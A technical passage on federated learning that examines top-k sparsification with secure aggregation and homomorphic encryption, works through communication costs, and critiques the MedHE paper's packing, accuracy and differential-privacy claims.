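*Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang, Zhu and Tang, 2026) describes a way to hide the positions without three separate servers. Each site renumbers the weights in a secret random order. If its largest changes are at positions 2 and 4, it might announce them as 3 and 1, with a random mask added to each value. Before training, it gives every other site a share of the key to its numbering and its masks. The sites then combine their shares to find the sum at the true positions, and no small group of them can work out another site's list.

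In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten sites and 1% density, accuracy was close to that of training without secure aggregation, even when up to half the sites dropped out. Accuracy was well above that of random-k.

The 1% applies only to the first of two messages. To remove the masks, each remaining site sends a second message whose size is

$$\frac{1}{U - T}$$

of a full update, where $U$ is the smallest number of sites that must remain and $T$ is the number that may collude. The test used $U = 5$ and $T = 3$, so the second message is half a full update. For a model of 1.2 million 32-bit weights, a site would send about 80 kB and then 2.4 MB. Earlier schemes of this type would need 4.8 MB and then 2.4 MB, so the saving is about two thirds.

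The preparation requires sending far more data. The key to a site's numbering is a table with a row and a column for every weight. In the paper's small example with four weights, a site has to send 16 numbers to each of the others. With the same values of $U$ and $T$ as in the test, 1.2 million weights would require 1.44 trillion numbers, or 5.8 TB, for each recipient. A site also needs a new numbering for every round, because reusing one would show when it sent the same position again. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the preparation grows with model size and suggest generating the tables from short random seeds. That would make the preparation practical, but the method would then protect only against attackers with limited computing power instead of any attacker.

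Even when the positions are hidden, the sum can reveal values from individual sites. If ten sites each pick 1% of the entries independently, about 96% of the non-zero entries in the sum come from just one site. The server receives those values exactly as the site computed them, although it doesn't know which site that was. With full updates, every entry would combine values from all ten sites. Sites that pick the same large entries would overlap more, but Xu and colleagues report that top-k lists usually have very little in common. Sparsification can therefore weaken secure aggregation, which makes adding noise to the sum even more important.

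### Encrypting a sparse update

Sparsification can greatly reduce the amount of data sent under homomorphic encryption if all sites send values for the same weights. With the settings from the Swedish heart study, 1% density would shrink an encrypted update of 1.2 million weights from about 60 MB to 0.6 MB, which is less than an unencrypted full update. The time saved is greatest for very large models. With 7 billion weights, sending an encrypted update at 100 Mbit/s would take less than five minutes instead of nearly eight hours.

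Encryption has the same problem as masking when hospitals send changes to different weights. The server adds encrypted blocks number by number, so if the first number is the change to weight 3 at one hospital and to weight 9 at another, the server adds two unrelated changes.

*MedHE* combines top-k and error feedback with this kind of encryption and reports a 97.5% reduction in communication. Its average accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary federated learning. The data were 4,142 patient-written drug reviews rather than hospital records, and the task was to tell whether a review described the drug as effective. The study divided the reviews among five simulated sites and trained a language model with 67 million weights for three rounds.

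The claimed saving depends on putting 64 values into each slot of an encrypted block, although a slot normally holds one number. With the paper's settings, even the whole range of a slot would leave fewer than four bits per value, and the server still has to be able to add them up. The paper also counts 8,192 slots per block, but this encryption scheme provides only 4,096 at that size. These are the totals for five sites at 10% density:

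| What the sites send | Data per round |
|---|---|
| Full updates, unencrypted | 1,277 MB |
| Sparse values, unencrypted, without positions | 128 MB |
| Sparse values, encrypted, one per slot | 3,830 MB |
| The paper's figure for MedHE | 32 MB |

The paper's figure would require encryption to shrink the sparse values to a quarter of their size, but encryption normally makes them much larger. With one value per slot, the encrypted sparse updates would be three times the size of unencrypted full updates, though still a tenth of the size of encrypted full updates, as expected at this density. The method also has no step that makes different sites choose the same positions. It smooths each site's threshold from round to round, but two sites with similar thresholds can still select different weights.

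The paper also reports an F1 of 0.950 at 89.5% accuracy, but that accuracy allows an F1 of at most 0.945. The model trained on pooled data scored worse than the federated ones (86.0% accuracy, F1 0.925). A model that labelled every review "effective" would get exactly those scores if 86% of the reviews were positive, so the pooled model is a poor baseline. Three rounds of training on such data provide little evidence about whether encrypted sparse training would work for a clinical model.

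The privacy proof wrongly multiplies ε by the density, an error that matters for sparsification generally. It would mean that sending 10% of the entries makes privacy ten times stronger. The theorem cited in the proof is about training on a random sample of people, where each person has a good chance of being left out. Top-k doesn't leave people out; it keeps the largest entries, which made up 93% of the update's length at 25% density in the earlier eight-entry example. Without the density factor, the paper's example of three rounds with σ = 1 has an ε of about 8, not 0.57. Reaching ε = 1 over three rounds would require a σ of about 6.5, not the 0.12 given in the paper.

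In the paper's attack tests, sparsification alone did not reduce the success rate of membership inference, which stayed at 74.8%, the same as for ordinary federated learning. Adding encryption lowered the rate to 50.1%, no better than guessing. That is the expected result for an attacker who can see only encrypted updates, but anyone who obtains the finished model, which the hospitals have to decrypt before they can use it, could still run the same attack.
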